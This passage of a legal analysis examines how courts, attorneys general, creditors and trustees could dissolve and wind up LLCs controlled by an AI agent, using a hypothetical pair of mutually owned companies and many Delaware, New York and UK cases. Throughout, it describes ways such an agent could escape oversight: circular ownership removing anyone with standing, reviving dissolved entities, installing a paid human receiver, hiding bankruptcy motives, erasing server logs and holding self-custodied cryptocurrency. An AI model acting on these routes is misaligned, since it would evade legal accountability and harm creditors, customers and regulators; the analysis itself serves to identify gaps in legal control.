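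The founder must also stop the agent from removing the clause. If the agent decides how the company's members vote, it can have them amend the agreement before the expiry date. The founder could prevent this by requiring an outsider, such as a law firm or a lender, to consent to any amendment. The outsider would have to remain independent and reachable for as long as the company lasted.

### Dissolution that nobody notices

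When an LLC loses its last member, no official receives a notice. Delaware's register doesn't list members, and expiry clauses are in private agreements. NCCUSL observes that the public record may not show whether an LLC that appears to be perpetual really is. Under the 2006 uniform act, a dissolved company can choose whether to file a statement of dissolution. If it files one, the law presumes, starting 90 days after the statement takes effect, that outsiders know about the dissolution.

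A company can therefore dissolve and place its usual orders the next day. Its bank has no reason to freeze the account, and its cloud provider has no reason to stop the software. The dissolution matters later, if someone in a lawsuit investigates the company's history and finds that it should have been winding up for years. Administrative dissolution is easier to discover because the state files a record and sends the company a copy.

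Even a dissolution that someone does notice may not be final. Under the Delaware Code, a company can often revoke its dissolution at any time before someone files a certificate of cancellation. Unless the operating agreement says otherwise, the power to revoke depends on how the company dissolved:

- After a vote to dissolve, the people whose votes were necessary can reverse the decision.
- After an expiry date or event, revocation needs the same consent as an amendment to the expiry clause.
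- After the loss of the last member, that member's personal representative can continue the company, and so can anyone who has acquired all of the ownership interests. Either must agree to the admission of a new member.

Revocation of a dissolution is retroactive, so the law treats the company as if it had never dissolved. A dissolution decreed by a court cannot be revoked this way.

The third rule weakens the 90-day limit considerably. Suppose a founder assigns all of the ownership interests in a Delaware LLC to a second company that the same agent runs, without making the second company a member, and then resigns. The first LLC dissolves after 90 days, and two years later a creditor points this out. The second company can still consent to continue the first and have a new member admitted, effective from the day the founder left, so the agent would have lost nothing by missing the deadline.

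The rule on expiry clauses is more useful to a cautious founder. If an amendment needs an outsider's consent, so does revoking the dissolution, and the agreement can also forbid revocation. The uniform act had no general procedure for reversing a dissolution until 2013. The procedure added that year requires the consent of every member and excludes companies that a court or the Secretary of State has dissolved.

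### Alpha and Beta

Alpha and Beta are Delaware companies that own each other, and the agent that runs them pays their bills on time. They currently meet none of the triggers for dissolution without a court.

| Trigger | Position of Alpha and Beta |
|---|---|
| No members | Not met. Each company is the other's member. |
| Members' vote to dissolve | Not met. The agent decides both votes. |
| Expiry date or event | Not met, unless the founder wrote one into the agreements. |
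| Three years of unpaid tax | Not met. The agent pays the annual tax for both companies. |
| Missing annual report | Does not apply. Delaware requires the annual tax from an LLC but no annual report. |
| No registered agent | Not met, but the registered agent could resign. |
| A year of inactivity | Does not apply. Neither company is a Wyoming DAO, and both are active. |

The registered agent is the weakest point. If the founder was the human contact for both companies, the registered agent has been writing to someone who doesn't answer, and it could resign for that reason alone. The AI agent would then have 30 days to find a replacement, but it might not learn of the resignation if the notice went only to the founder.

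Suppose it missed the notice for Beta but not for Alpha. After 30 days the state would cancel Beta's certificate. Beta would no longer exist as a legal person, so Alpha would presumably have lost its only member. If Beta had only dissolved, it would still exist while it wound up, and under the Delaware Code a member's dissolution does not by itself dissolve the company it belongs to. After Beta's cancellation, Alpha would have 90 days to gain a new member, unless its operating agreement set a different period. If nobody did anything, Beta would be cancelled and Alpha dissolved by about four months after the resignation.

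The agent could probably repair the damage by having someone apply to revive Beta. Revival would treat Beta as if it had existed throughout, which would support an argument that Alpha had never been without a member. During those four months, the process would not have affected the $1.2 million in cryptocurrency or either cloud account.

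## Dissolution ordered by a court at the request of owners, creditors or the state

A court can dissolve an LLC that pays every fee and meets every deadline, but only if someone with standing (the right to bring that request) asks it to. Owners and managers must show that the company no longer works, creditors must show that it isn't paying its debts, and the state must show that somebody is abusing the company's legal form. If an AI-run LLC has no human members, no unpaid bills and no known offenses, there may be nobody with a reason that a court would accept.

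### Members and managers

The Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery dissolve an LLC on an application "by or for a member or manager". The applicant must show that it is "not reasonably practicable" to carry on the business in conformity with the operating agreement. The statute doesn't define the phrase, so judges have worked out its meaning, at first mostly in disputes between two owners who each held half the company. New York Business Divorce, a legal blog about such disputes, quotes the now-standard account of the test, which lists three circumstances: a deadlocked vote at board level, no way around the deadlock in the operating agreement, and finances so poor that there is effectively no business to operate.

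The court sets a high bar for dissolution. In 2022 Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed a petition to dissolve Doehler Dry Ingredient Solutions, a dried-food business. The petitioner, Davis, was a manager who held 25 percent through another company. Davis alleged that the other members had frozen Davis out, borrowed money without the required unanimous consent, hacked Davis's email and set up a competitor. Davis also promised to withhold consent from nine important decisions. Will called this a "contrived attempt to manufacture deadlock" and treated the unapproved borrowing as a possible breach of contract, which is not a reason to dissolve a company. The agreement also contained a buyout procedure that Davis hadn't used. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2023.

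An AI-run LLC would rarely meet this test. If one program decides every vote, the members can't deadlock. If the operating agreement allows any lawful business and tells the company to do whatever the program determines, the company conforms to the agreement as long as the program keeps producing decisions. A human member who thought the agent dangerous would have to prove instead that the company could not function. That would be easy to prove if the agent stopped running and the agreement provided no other way to make decisions, but a court order would then no longer be needed to stop the agent.

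NCCUSL's uniform act gives members better grounds. A member can ask a court to dissolve the company because substantially all of its activities are unlawful, because the people in control have acted illegally or fraudulently, or because they have oppressed the member who is asking. An operating agreement can't remove the court's power to act on these grounds. But the petitioner must still be a member. Suppose an agent used an LLC only for fraud, and the LLC's sole member was a second LLC that the agent also ran. Even if the evidence of illegality were overwhelming, only the second LLC could petition under these provisions.

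### Waiving the right to petition

In Delaware, members can waive even their narrow statutory right to ask a court for dissolution. In the leading case, *R&R Capital, LLC v. Buck & Doe Run Valley Farms, LLC* (Chandler 2008), two New York companies had invested more than $9.7 million in a group of Delaware LLCs that a manager, Linda Merritt, had sole power to run. The investors came to believe that Merritt was defrauding the LLCs, and they asked the Court of Chancery to dissolve nine of them. In seven of the nine, the members had waived that right in advance. The court enforced the waiver and dismissed the claims against those seven.

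Chancellor Chandler reasoned that under the statute a court "may" dissolve a company but doesn't have to. He also reasoned that the right to seek dissolution protects members rather than outsiders, and that members can look after themselves in negotiations. Members can also have a sound business reason to waive that right. Lenders often treat a dissolution petition as a default, so a single unhappy member could put all of a company's loans into default by filing one.

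Chandler argued that the waiver wouldn't leave anyone at the mercy of people acting in bad faith, because Delaware law implies a duty of good faith in every operating agreement and doesn't let members remove it. The investors' mistake was not suing Merritt. This argument is weaker for an AI-run LLC, because the duty binds the parties to the agreement and software can't be a party. A member could still sue the company or the other members, but there might be no human in Merritt's position for the court to question or hold liable.

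A founder may not need an explicit waiver. In *Huatuco* (2013), the court found that members had opted out of judicial dissolution because their agreement dealt with members' rights and dissolution in general terms and gave them no right to petition. New York Business Divorce's *Contractarianism Gone Wild in Delaware* (2014) questioned whether the decision took freedom of contract too far. Bayern's suggestion that a careful drafter would stop members from seeking dissolution is therefore realistic in Delaware, at least for their statutory right to seek it.

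Two of the nine racehorse companies, Pandora Farms and Pandora Racing, had a different defense. The investors weren't members of either company, but of a third LLC that was the sole member of both. Chandler found no authority for letting a member of an LLC petition to dissolve that LLC's subsidiary. A human who owns an AI-run LLC through a holding company must therefore get the holding company to file the petition, which may be impossible for an owner who doesn't control it.

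The investors also complained that Merritt was still operating seven LLCs whose certificates the state had cancelled. If so, these companies kept doing business after losing their legal existence, even though a court could summon the human in charge.

### When equity lets someone else petition

The Court of Chancery is a court of equity, so it can sometimes act where the ordinary rules would leave an injustice without a remedy. Laster (2015) used this power in *In re Carlisle Etcetera LLC* to let a company seek the dissolution of an LLC of which it was neither a member nor a manager.

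Two businesses each put $11.1 million into Carlisle, an LLC formed to buy a bankrupt seller of women's clothing. One then moved its half to a subsidiary for tax reasons. Under Delaware's default rules, the parent stopped being a member when it transferred its interest, and the subsidiary became only an assignee, with a right to payouts but no vote. The board deadlocked two to two, and a chief executive from the other business kept running the company without oversight. Neither the parent nor the subsidiary had standing under the statute to seek dissolution, and the other business did not want to dissolve a company it already controlled.

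Vice Chancellor Laster allowed the subsidiary's case to continue. Nothing in the statute's text described it as the only way to dissolve an LLC, and Laster thought that a statute removing the court's traditional powers could violate Delaware's constitution. Laster also argued that private parties can't create a separate legal person or limited liability by contract, because only the state can grant these. The state therefore keeps an interest in its courts being able to dissolve an LLC "when equity demands". Laster concluded that members who waive the statutory right to seek dissolution do not waive the right to seek it in equity.

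This reasoning is the best starting point in Delaware law for challenging a company that has escaped human control. A chief executive who answers to nobody because the owners are powerless is in much the same position as an AI agent with an operating agreement that nobody can amend. But the decision concerned only whether the case could go ahead, and Laster relied heavily on the facts that the two sides had agreed to be equal partners and had both treated the subsidiary as a member. He also distinguished creditors, for whom the law provides other remedies.

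The exception has since proved narrow. In *SolarReserve* (2020), a business had indirectly controlled the holding company that formed an LLC to build a solar power plant in Nevada. The LLC defaulted on its funding from the US Department of Energy, and the department foreclosed. The business then asked for dissolution in equity. According to LexBlog, Vice Chancellor Slights required a petitioner from outside the company to explain "in a convincing manner" why equity should override the statute and the agreement, and held that the business had not done so. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Non-Member, Non-Manager's Bid for Equitable Dissolution of LLC* concludes that equity won't help a party recover rights it bargained away.

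A founder who deliberately hands an LLC to an agent has given up those rights. If the founder kept a right to payouts, the court's treatment of the subsidiary in *Carlisle* would be a useful precedent, and the founder could argue that the agent had changed so much that the original arrangement no longer made sense. A neighbor, a competitor or a worried researcher has no stake in the company. Laster's argument about the state's interest is a reason for the court to be available, but it doesn't give them standing.

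### Delaware's attorney general

The state can petition to dissolve an LLC without owning any interest in it. Under the Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2026), the Court of Chancery can cancel an LLC's certificate at the Attorney General's request for "abuse or misuse of its limited liability company powers, privileges or existence" and appoint somebody to wind up the company's affairs. An operating agreement can't waive this power, because the Attorney General isn't a party to the agreement.

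Delaware's Attorney General has had the power to seek an LLC's dissolution in court only since July 2018, but already had a similar power over corporations. The Attorney General first used it against Backpage, a classified-advertising website involved in sex trafficking. Federal agents seized the site in April 2018, but Backpage.com LLC was still in good standing on Delaware's register that August, according to Delaware Public Media's *AG Denn seeks to dissolve Backpage.com LLC* (2018). In November, the Attorney General filed against that company and three related LLCs, all four of which had already pleaded guilty to crimes.

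The companies agreed to a judgment the following June. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019), the business had stopped operating by then and had agreed to forfeit its assets. But cancellation was to wait until 31 days after the federal criminal case ended, because the federal prosecutor wanted the companies to exist until the case and related claims were over. Delaware's action would therefore only remove the companies from the register after criminal law had stopped the business.

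The next group of cases followed the same order. In September 2019 the Attorney General asked the court to cancel the certificates of 15 LLCs and corporations (Delaware Department of Justice, *Attorney General seeks dissolution of 15 Delaware LLCs and corporations*, 2019). They included companies of Paul Manafort and Michael Cohen, both former associates of Donald Trump, and companies that laundered money for drug traffickers. For each, the state could cite a guilty plea, a conviction, a federal court finding or a US sanctions listing. One company, Masters International, had been on the sanctions list since February 2009, more than ten years before Delaware filed.

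The words "abuse or misuse" don't require a conviction, so an attorney general could act against an AI-run LLC before any criminal court did. Courts usually find a company guilty through the acts of a human employee or representative, so a company with no humans in it might be hard to convict of any crime that requires intent. If Delaware kept waiting for a conviction, it might never act. The Attorney General would instead have to prove the abuse directly from customers' complaints, bank records and whatever the cloud providers had kept.

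In a bolder petition, the Attorney General would argue that running an LLC with no human member is a misuse of the form, even if the company has harmed nobody. Delaware's draft AIC bill could help either side. The Attorney General could say that a state which offers a supervised form for AI-managed companies does not expect agents to use the unsupervised one. The company's lawyer could reply that the legislature evidently doesn't regard management by software as an abuse, and that the LLC statute provides for maximum freedom of contract. The company has the easier case while the bill remains a draft, because it has not broken any rule.

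### New York's reluctance, and an exception

The cases Delaware has announced mostly involve companies that had already lost elsewhere. New York's attempt to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights organization, shows how one judge treated a defendant that contested the case.

The NRA is a New York not-for-profit corporation with millions of members. In August 2020 the state's Attorney General alleged that its leaders had diverted millions of dollars for their own benefit, including more than $1 million spent on private flights on which the chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, wasn't a passenger. The state asked the court to dissolve the organization, remove the leaders and make them repay the money. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General's Bid* (2022), the judge dismissed the request for dissolution on March 2, 2022.

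In *People v. National Rifle Association of America* (FindLaw), the judge assumed the allegations were true and still found them insufficient for dissolution. New York precedent going back to 1890 requires a "grave, substantial and continuing abuse" that harms the public. The alleged misconduct by the NRA's leaders had mainly harmed the NRA and its members, which the judge could address by removing the leaders and recovering money. The judge thought dissolution "should be the last option, not the first", and it could also affect the members' freedom of speech and assembly.

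An AI-run LLC could not rely on all of these arguments. If it had no human members, dissolving it would not affect anyone's freedom of assembly. The milder remedies that made dissolution unnecessary for the NRA also depended on people whom a court could remove from office and order to pay. A judge could order an AI-run company to replace its software, but the company would rely on that same software to carry out the order. This might lead a judge to consider dissolution earlier, although the NRA decision would still favor a company whose agent had caused only private losses.

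New York courts dissolve companies that prey on the public. The NRA opinion cites Northern Leasing, which tricked small-business owners into unfair leases for card-payment equipment, and a school that used refunds it owed to former students to cover its own cash shortages. Courts have also dissolved companies that existed mainly as a cover for illegal activity. An agent whose business consisted of defrauding customers would fit these precedents well, but the outcome would be less certain if it ran a useful business and occasionally cheated.

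The same judge, Joel Cohen, dissolved another company with almost no difficulty in 2025. Someone had formed a New York LLC using the name and address of a stranger, who complained to the Attorney General. The company never answered the petition. In *People v Source of Wisdom LLC*, Cohen (2025) ordered its dissolution "forthwith" because of the false formation papers, and didn't need to find out who was behind the company.

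A founder who names a fictitious human in an LLC's filings takes the same risk. But this case was easy because the company did not respond. If an agent read the company's mail and hired a lawyer, the court would examine the case the way it examined the NRA's.

### The United Kingdom's public-interest petition

British law gives the government a stronger version of this power. Under the *Insolvency Act 1986*, a minister who decides after an investigation that winding up a company is "expedient in the public interest" can petition a court, which may order the winding-up if that is "just and equitable". The court can make this order even if the company is solvent. Taylor Wessing (2025) observes, in a note on the tax authority's similar power, that the company's business ends whether or not it is solvent.

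Richards (2008), in *Abacrombie & Co Ltd, Re*, explains that a court weighs the grounds for winding up a company against the reasons not to, and that falling below a minimum standard of commercial morality can be enough. The minister doesn't have to prove that the company broke the law. Courts also give little weight to reforms that a company makes once it faces a petition, which would matter for an AI agent because it could quickly rewrite its procedures and tell the judge that the problem was solved.

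The Abacrombie company ran an unregulated business advising people on how to go bankrupt. For clients who shared a home with a partner, it arranged for the partner to buy the client's share and typically kept 70 to 90 percent of the proceeds as its fee, leaving little for creditors. The minister petitioned on August 22, 2008, and asked for a provisional liquidator to control the company until the court decided the case. A judge refused that request because the company promised to restrict how it did business. The company could not survive under those restrictions and closed on October 3, before the trial began.

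A court can also act immediately. In *Allso v Secretary Of State For Trade & Industry* (The National Archives), a case about companies allegedly used for fraud, the court appointed provisional liquidators on the day in 2003 that the minister presented the petitions. Such an interim order does more against an active business than a final order a year later, provided the liquidator can get control of the bank account and the passwords.

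British judges don't grant every petition. They wound up one company because its scheme misused insolvency law and showed a lack of commercial probity, according to Counsel's *Secretary of State for Business, Innovation and Skills v PAG Management Services*. But in 2019 a judge dismissed petitions against two companies that ran schemes to avoid or reduce business property taxes, according to Erskine Chambers' *Dismissal of public-interest winding-up petitions* (2019). In a 2021 case, the minister argued that three companies should be wound up because they hadn't explained why they had received certain money, but the judge dismissed the petitions against two of them, according to Erskine Chambers' *Public Interest Winding Up*.

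Officials who couldn't find out who or what ran a company would have a reason to investigate it, but the 2021 case suggests that they would probably need evidence of some further harm to the public before a court would dissolve it.

The procedure also relies on a human who can answer for the company. Abacrombie's owner openly acknowledged making its decisions, represented it at the trial and was cross-examined on five written statements. UK companies need a human director, so a court there will normally have somebody to question. A Delaware court hearing a similar case against an AI-run LLC might have only the agent's logs to examine.

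### How long the cases took

The time between a request and a result ranged from six weeks to 19 months in the cases below.

| Case | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source of Wisdom LLC, New York | Motion dated October 7, 2025 | Dissolved November 19, 2025. The company never appeared. |
| Abacrombie, UK | August 22, 2008 | Company closed October 3, 2008. Judgment October 23. |
| Backpage's four LLCs, Delaware | November 2018 | Agreed judgment in June 2019, with cancellation delayed until after the federal case. |
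| Michael Cohen's two LLCs, Delaware | September 2019 | Agreed judgment in October 2020. |
| Vanguard Insolvency and three related companies, UK | January 15, 2021 | Final hearing in 2022. |
| NRA, New York | August 2020 | Request for dissolution dismissed in March 2022. |

The Michael Cohen case took just over a year even though Cohen cooperated fully on the settlement (Delaware Department of Justice, *DOJ secures Cohen LLC revocations*, 2020). In *Secretary of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy v Vanguard Insolvency*, Hodge was still deciding in 2022 whether to wind up companies that the minister had wanted to close since the previous January. An agent could defend itself in court in the hope of a similar delay.

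These cases are a small sample, and governments tend to announce the ones they win. Abacrombie contested its petition at trial, and the court ruled within about two months, while the NRA waited 19 months for a ruling on dissolution. Software can move money in seconds, so even if a judgment took only two months, a regulator facing an urgent danger would depend on interim orders.

### Creditors and involuntary bankruptcy

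Creditors can't use Delaware's main dissolution provision. Chandler cites an earlier decision in which the court refused to let a supposed creditor join a member's dissolution case, on the ground that outsiders have no interest in that kind of petition. A creditor can ask the Court of Chancery for a receiver after someone files a certificate of cancellation for the company, but an agent that wants to keep trading won't file one.

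Federal law gives creditors a more useful tool, the involuntary bankruptcy petition, with which they ask a US bankruptcy court to place a debtor in bankruptcy against its will. The petitioners must hold claims above an inflation-adjusted legal minimum, and several must join if the debtor has many creditors. Their claims can't be in genuine dispute. If the company contests the petition, they generally have to show that it isn't paying its debts as they fall due. In a liquidation, a trustee then takes over the company's property.

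A creditors' petition doesn't depend on human owners or managers, requires no proof of fraud or abuse, and can't be waived for the creditors by an operating agreement. But it is available only against a company that fails to pay its debts, so an agent can avoid it by keeping enough cash and settling with anyone who seems likely to file. Creditors also have little reason to care whether an agent is dangerous once it has paid them. If a petition fails, the court can make the creditors who filed it pay the company's legal costs, so few will file just to protect the public.

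A fraud victim, such as a customer who paid for goods that never arrived, has a claim against the company, but the company can dispute it. The victim may also have to sue and win a judgment before seeking dissolution, and a lawsuit costs far more than most online purchases.

A company can also use bankruptcy to resist dissolution. In January 2021, five months after New York sued, the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas while announcing that it was in its strongest financial condition in years. LaPierre said publicly that the plan involved "dumping New York", and he hadn't told most of the board about it. In May, after a twelve-day trial, the bankruptcy court dismissed the filing because the NRA had not made it in good faith. An agent could try the same maneuver, and would do better not to publicize its reasons.

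### Alpha and Beta

Suppose that Alpha and Beta are solvent, pay everyone on time and have broken no law. Because they own each other, the agent controls the only two members that could petition under Delaware's statute. No human owns either company, even indirectly. If a human did own one of them through another company, the Pandora ruling would prevent that human from petitioning directly to dissolve it.

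The founder kept no rights, so a court would probably reject a petition from the founder, as it did SolarReserve's. The registered agent, the bank and the cloud providers are owed nothing. The Attorney General could ask for cancellation but would have to argue that circular ownership with no human in it is itself an abuse of the LLC form. A judge might agree, but more probably nobody in government would know that the arrangement existed.

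Now suppose that the agent uses Beta to sell computer parts that it doesn't have. It takes $300 from each of 2,000 buyers and delivers nothing. Several people now have a reason to act:

- The buyers are owed $600,000 between them. Those who win judgments and remain unpaid can seek Beta's involuntary bankruptcy. The agent could slow them down by refunding the few who sue.
- The Attorney General can ask the court to cancel Beta's certificate, with widespread consumer fraud as the abuse. A conviction would make the case simpler but is not a requirement.
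- Other states' attorneys general can sue Beta under their own consumer laws, although they would have to leave its cancellation to Delaware.

Alpha is a separate problem, because it sold nothing to these buyers. Delaware's attorney general has named groups of related companies in the same complaint before, as with Backpage, and could do so here. The state would have to discover the connection, which isn't on the public register, and then show that somebody had misused Alpha too. Showing misuse might not be hard if Alpha had received the proceeds or owned the servers behind the fraud.

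The circular ownership that protected the two companies could then help the authorities. If the court appointed a receiver for Beta before cancelling Beta's certificate, the receiver should be able to exercise Beta's rights as Alpha's only member. The Delaware statute allows applications "for" a member as well as by one. Chandler assumed, without deciding, that the two differ and that a member who waives its own right to apply can't waive other people's right to apply on its behalf. A receiver could therefore try to petition for Alpha's dissolution even if Alpha's agreement contained a waiver. There would still be a dispute over whether Alpha's business had become impracticable, and the receiver might have to rely on equity.

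If the cancellation came first, Alpha would presumably have 90 days to find a new member, as it would if Beta had lost its registered agent. Beta's bankruptcy could have a similar effect, because under Delaware's default rules a member that enters bankruptcy stops being a member, but a well-advised agent would have changed that default in Alpha's operating agreement.

The agent would keep running both companies in the meantime unless the court made an interim order. In the racehorse case, ten days after the investors filed, the Court of Chancery ordered the companies to preserve their assets. A court could make the same order against Alpha and Beta, and the bank would probably freeze the $300,000 once it received the order. But the agent would still hold the keys to the $1.2 million in cryptocurrency.

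## Winding up: who takes control of the company, its money and its software

When a court dissolves an LLC, whoever was already running the company winds it up by default. An AI agent that controls an LLC could therefore be left in charge of liquidating it.

### The agent as its own liquidator

Under the Delaware Code, a manager winds up the company unless that manager dissolved it wrongfully. If there is no manager, the members wind it up or choose someone to do so, by a majority of the profit shares. Software can't be a manager or member, but this makes little difference to Alpha, because its only member, Beta, does whatever the agent decides.

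To wind up a company, someone has to take control of its property, collect what others owe it, pay its creditors, distribute the rest and file for cancellation. An agent could do much of this well, since it already has the records and passwords. But paying creditors uses up the money the agent needs to rent servers, and cancellation ends the company it acts through. The rules also allow delay. Delaware sets no deadline, and the uniform act from NCCUSL lets a dissolved company keep its business running "as a going concern for a reasonable time", since an operating business usually sells for more than a closed one. An agent could carry on as before and say it was preparing for a sale.

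Human managers also stall during winding up. In 2014 the Court of Chancery decided a dispute between Comerica, a bank, and Global Payments Direct over Alliance, the LLC through which Global processed the bank's card payments. Global held 51 percent of Alliance and controlled three of its five representatives. According to Dreisbach and Clark (2014), in *Chancery Appoints Liquidating Trustee to Assist With Windup*, Global allegedly tripled its fees after Alliance dissolved. Global also stalled over dividing up the merchants and refused to give Comerica the information it needed to switch processors. According to Justia's *Comerica Bank v. Global Payments Direct, Inc., et al*, the court ordered Global to hand over the information at Alliance's expense and put an outsider in charge of completing the winding up.

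### Replacing the agent with a liquidating trustee

That outsider was a liquidating trustee, someone the court appoints to carry out or oversee a winding up. The applicant must show "cause", which the statute doesn't define. Global argued that there was no deadlock for a trustee to break, because it had the votes to decide everything. The court found cause anyway, because the parties' history suggested they "would be unable or unwilling" to finish the winding up in an orderly or timely way. It also held that managers have a duty to distribute the assets as promptly as is consistent with maximizing their value.

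This test fits an AI-run LLC much better than the dissolution test, because a court can treat an agent's slowness or evasiveness as cause even without a deadlock. In 2008, Chandler dismissed most of the dissolution claims brought by R&R Capital, the racehorse investor. The following year, R&R Capital persuaded the court to appoint a receiver in a case against Linda Merritt, because their working relationship was "to put it mildly, dysfunctional".

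It is difficult to find someone who can apply for a liquidating trustee, because only a member, a manager, or a member's personal representative or assignee is eligible. Creditors can't apply, and neither can the Attorney General, who has to use the separate power to seek cancellation. In Alpha's case, only Beta qualifies, so a human would have to take control of Beta and then apply in its name.

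However, a cautious founder could make use of the word "assignee" by assigning a small share of the company's payouts to a trusted person who has no vote and no role in the business. After a dissolution, that person could ask the court to take the winding up away from the agent.

The process can still be slow. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Coral Gables Luxury Holdings* (2025) concerned a company that dissolved in January 2019, when it sold its only property for about $16 million net. Its two members had not discussed the business since 2015 and could not agree on a trustee. In September 2024, one member asked the court to appoint a trustee. The other objected that there was nothing to liquidate, because the money was in an escrow account that neither could draw on alone. The court granted the request in May 2025, more than six years after the dissolution.

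### Receivers for a company that no longer exists

Once someone has filed a certificate of cancellation, section 18-805 of the Delaware Code lets creditors, members, managers and anyone else who shows "good cause" ask for a receiver. The receiver can bring and defend lawsuits and do whatever else the company could have done to settle its unfinished business.

The section mentions only cancellation by filing that certificate. If the state cancelled Beta for unpaid tax or for lack of a registered agent, nobody would have filed one. A creditor would have to argue that the section applied anyway, or ask the court to use its general powers as a court of equity.

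Linda Cook's long-running asbestos case against Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC shows how receiverships work in practice. Cook alleged that her late husband had been exposed to asbestos in gaskets made by the company and other manufacturers. On August 30, 2022, the company's lawyers said it would produce a witness to answer questions about its assets and insurance. The company filed for cancellation the same day. When Cook asked the Court of Chancery for a receiver, a law firm opposed her on behalf of the cancelled company.

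Zurn (2023) ruled in *In re Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC* that a cancelled LLC can't make decisions or hire a lawyer until the court appoints someone to act for it. Once Beta was cancelled, the agent therefore couldn't defend it. But Reinz's sole member, a company called DCo, had paid for the lawyers and later joined the case in its own name. Alpha could do the same for Beta, with the agent choosing the lawyer.

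A receiver also depends on other people for information. In Reinz, the receiver had to ask the court to compel DCo to provide documents and cooperate. DCo replied, among other things, that the court had no jurisdiction over it, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC* (2023). The receiver took office in August 2023 and delivered a final report in March 2025. With an AI-run LLC, the most useful evidence might be logs on a rented server that the agent can erase.

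Courts must also vet anyone who volunteers to be the receiver. VBR Agency was a cancelled insurance broker whose only manager was also a cancelled company, so nobody could respond when Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner sued. A former director of the manager offered to become VBR's receiver. Laster (2022), in *In re VBR Agency, LLC*, refused to consider the request without details of the volunteer's record with regulators and courts, conflicts of interest, and who would pay for the defense. Laster also wanted regular reports, probably every quarter, and pointed to a rule that a sole receiver must live in Delaware unless the court makes an exception.

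Laster worried that "questionable individuals" might use the courts to gain control of Delaware companies. An agent could try this by paying a human to apply for appointment. Without checks like Laster's, a court could appoint that person and so hand the company back to the agent.

### Paying creditors and reserving for the next ten years

Before a dissolved Delaware LLC distributes anything to its members, it must pay or provide for the claims it knows about, those already in court, and those likely to surface within ten years of dissolution. If there isn't enough money, creditors with equal priority share it in proportion to what the company owes them. Suppose Beta owns the $300,000 bank account and owes $600,000 to the buyers of its nonexistent computer parts. Each buyer would get back half of what they paid, less a share of the winding-up costs.

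The ten-year provision requires a forecast. If Beta had also sold real battery chargers, and a few customers had complained of overheating, whoever wound it up would have to estimate how many more chargers might overheat and provide enough to cover the likely injuries. They could do this with insurance instead of leaving cash in an account for ten years.

The company must base its forecast on "facts known to the limited liability company". What a company's people know ordinarily counts as known to the company, but it is unclear whether facts that appear only in the agent's logs would count as known to Beta. If they did, an agent that stores every message might have to provide for far more claims than a human manager who forgets some messages.

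The uniform act lets a dissolved company close off old claims. The company can write to its known creditors and set a deadline of at least 120 days for submitting claims. If it rejects a claim, the creditor has 90 days to sue. For everyone else, the company can publish a newspaper notice that bars claims after five years. An agent could easily complete this paperwork, and few of Beta's online customers would see a notice in a local newspaper.

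If a company cancels itself without making proper provision, the court can undo the cancellation so that creditors can sue the company. The court did this in a 2018 case because the company knew of plausible claims and had kept no reserve for them, according to Potter Anderson's *Capone v. LDH Mgmt. Holdings, LLC*. *Chancery Declines to Appoint Receiver for Dissolved LLC* (2025) describes a case in which the court considered whether the claims came too late and declined to appoint a receiver, even though the company was accused of making no provision for specified obligations.

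Cook also failed in the end. Cook had needed to show only a reasonable likelihood that Reinz still had assets to get a receiver, but had to prove that the company had more likely than not broken the winding-up rules to undo the cancellation. Zurn (2026), in the final *In re Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC* opinion, found that the company's supposed insurance rights and legal claims could not realistically pay anyone. The cancellation stood because a company with no assets doesn't have to set any aside. That ruling came more than three years after Cook had filed.

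An agent could exploit this rule by emptying a company before cancelling it. The Delaware Code partly addresses this by making a member who knowingly receives money that should have gone to creditors in the winding up repay it, though usually only if someone sues within three years. Beta's only member is Alpha, so a receiver for Beta could sue Alpha to recover the money, if Alpha still had it.

### What a bankruptcy trustee can do

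A liquidating trustee or receiver mostly has the powers the company had. A bankruptcy trustee has additional powers under federal law, and Beta's unpaid creditors could have one appointed by filing an involuntary petition.

- The petition automatically halts most lawsuits and debt collection against the company, so creditors don't race one another for its assets.
- The trustee can demand the company's property from whoever holds it and question people under oath about where it went.
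- The trustee can recover some payments that the company made before the petition. These include payments that favored one creditor over the others, if the company made them within 90 days, or within a year if the creditor was an insider such as an affiliated company.
- The trustee can also recover property that the company gave away to cheat its creditors, or sold too cheaply while insolvent, in the previous two years. State law often allows the trustee to go back further.

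These powers would help if the agent had moved Beta's earnings to Alpha. A liquidating trustee would have to show that Beta itself had a claim to the money, while a bankruptcy trustee can challenge the transfer on behalf of the creditors.

But an involuntary petition gives the agent some warning. Until the court rules on the petition, the company can normally keep using its property, unless a judge appoints an interim trustee. Creditors who suspected that an AI agent controlled the company would need to ask for one on the day they filed. The trustee can sue to recover money the company transfers in the meantime, but only from a recipient the trustee can find.

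### The bank account, the servers and the wallet

The $300,000 in the bank is the easiest asset to control. The bank is in the United States, has staff who read court orders, and can replace the agent's login with the trustee's. The main risk is that the agent will empty the account as soon as it learns of the case. The creditors should therefore ask the judge to freeze the account before the agent hears about the application, which a judge can do in urgent cases.

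The cloud accounts are contracts between the companies and the two providers. A trustee takes a company's place as the customer and can close its accounts. Both providers would have to act at the same time, since the agent can run on either. If one account belongs to Alpha and the other to Beta, the trustee needs authority over both companies.

The keys to the $1.2 million wallet may be on one of the servers, and closing the accounts immediately could destroy the only copy. A careful trustee would have the providers cut the servers off from the internet and copy their disks before shutting anything down. Even then, the agent might have encrypted the keys or stored them somewhere else.

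Cryptocurrency is harder to recover because no institution has to approve a transfer. The network accepts any payment signed with the right key, which is in effect a very long secret number. A judge can declare that the trustee owns the coins, but the trustee can't move them without the key.

Institutions can block access to some cryptocurrency. If the agent keeps its coins with an exchange, the exchange can freeze them much as a bank would. Some issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, can also block particular wallets. Since most cryptocurrencies record every payment publicly, a trustee can watch the coins and act if they reach an exchange. An agent that keeps bitcoin in its own wallet and pays only people who accept bitcoin could avoid all of these controls.

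### Contempt of court

Judges usually deal with a missing password by ordering someone to reveal it. If that person refuses, the judge can hold them in contempt and fine them daily or jail them until they comply. An order against a company also binds the officers and employees who know about it. If a human director held Alpha's wallet key, they would probably hand it over under threat of jail.

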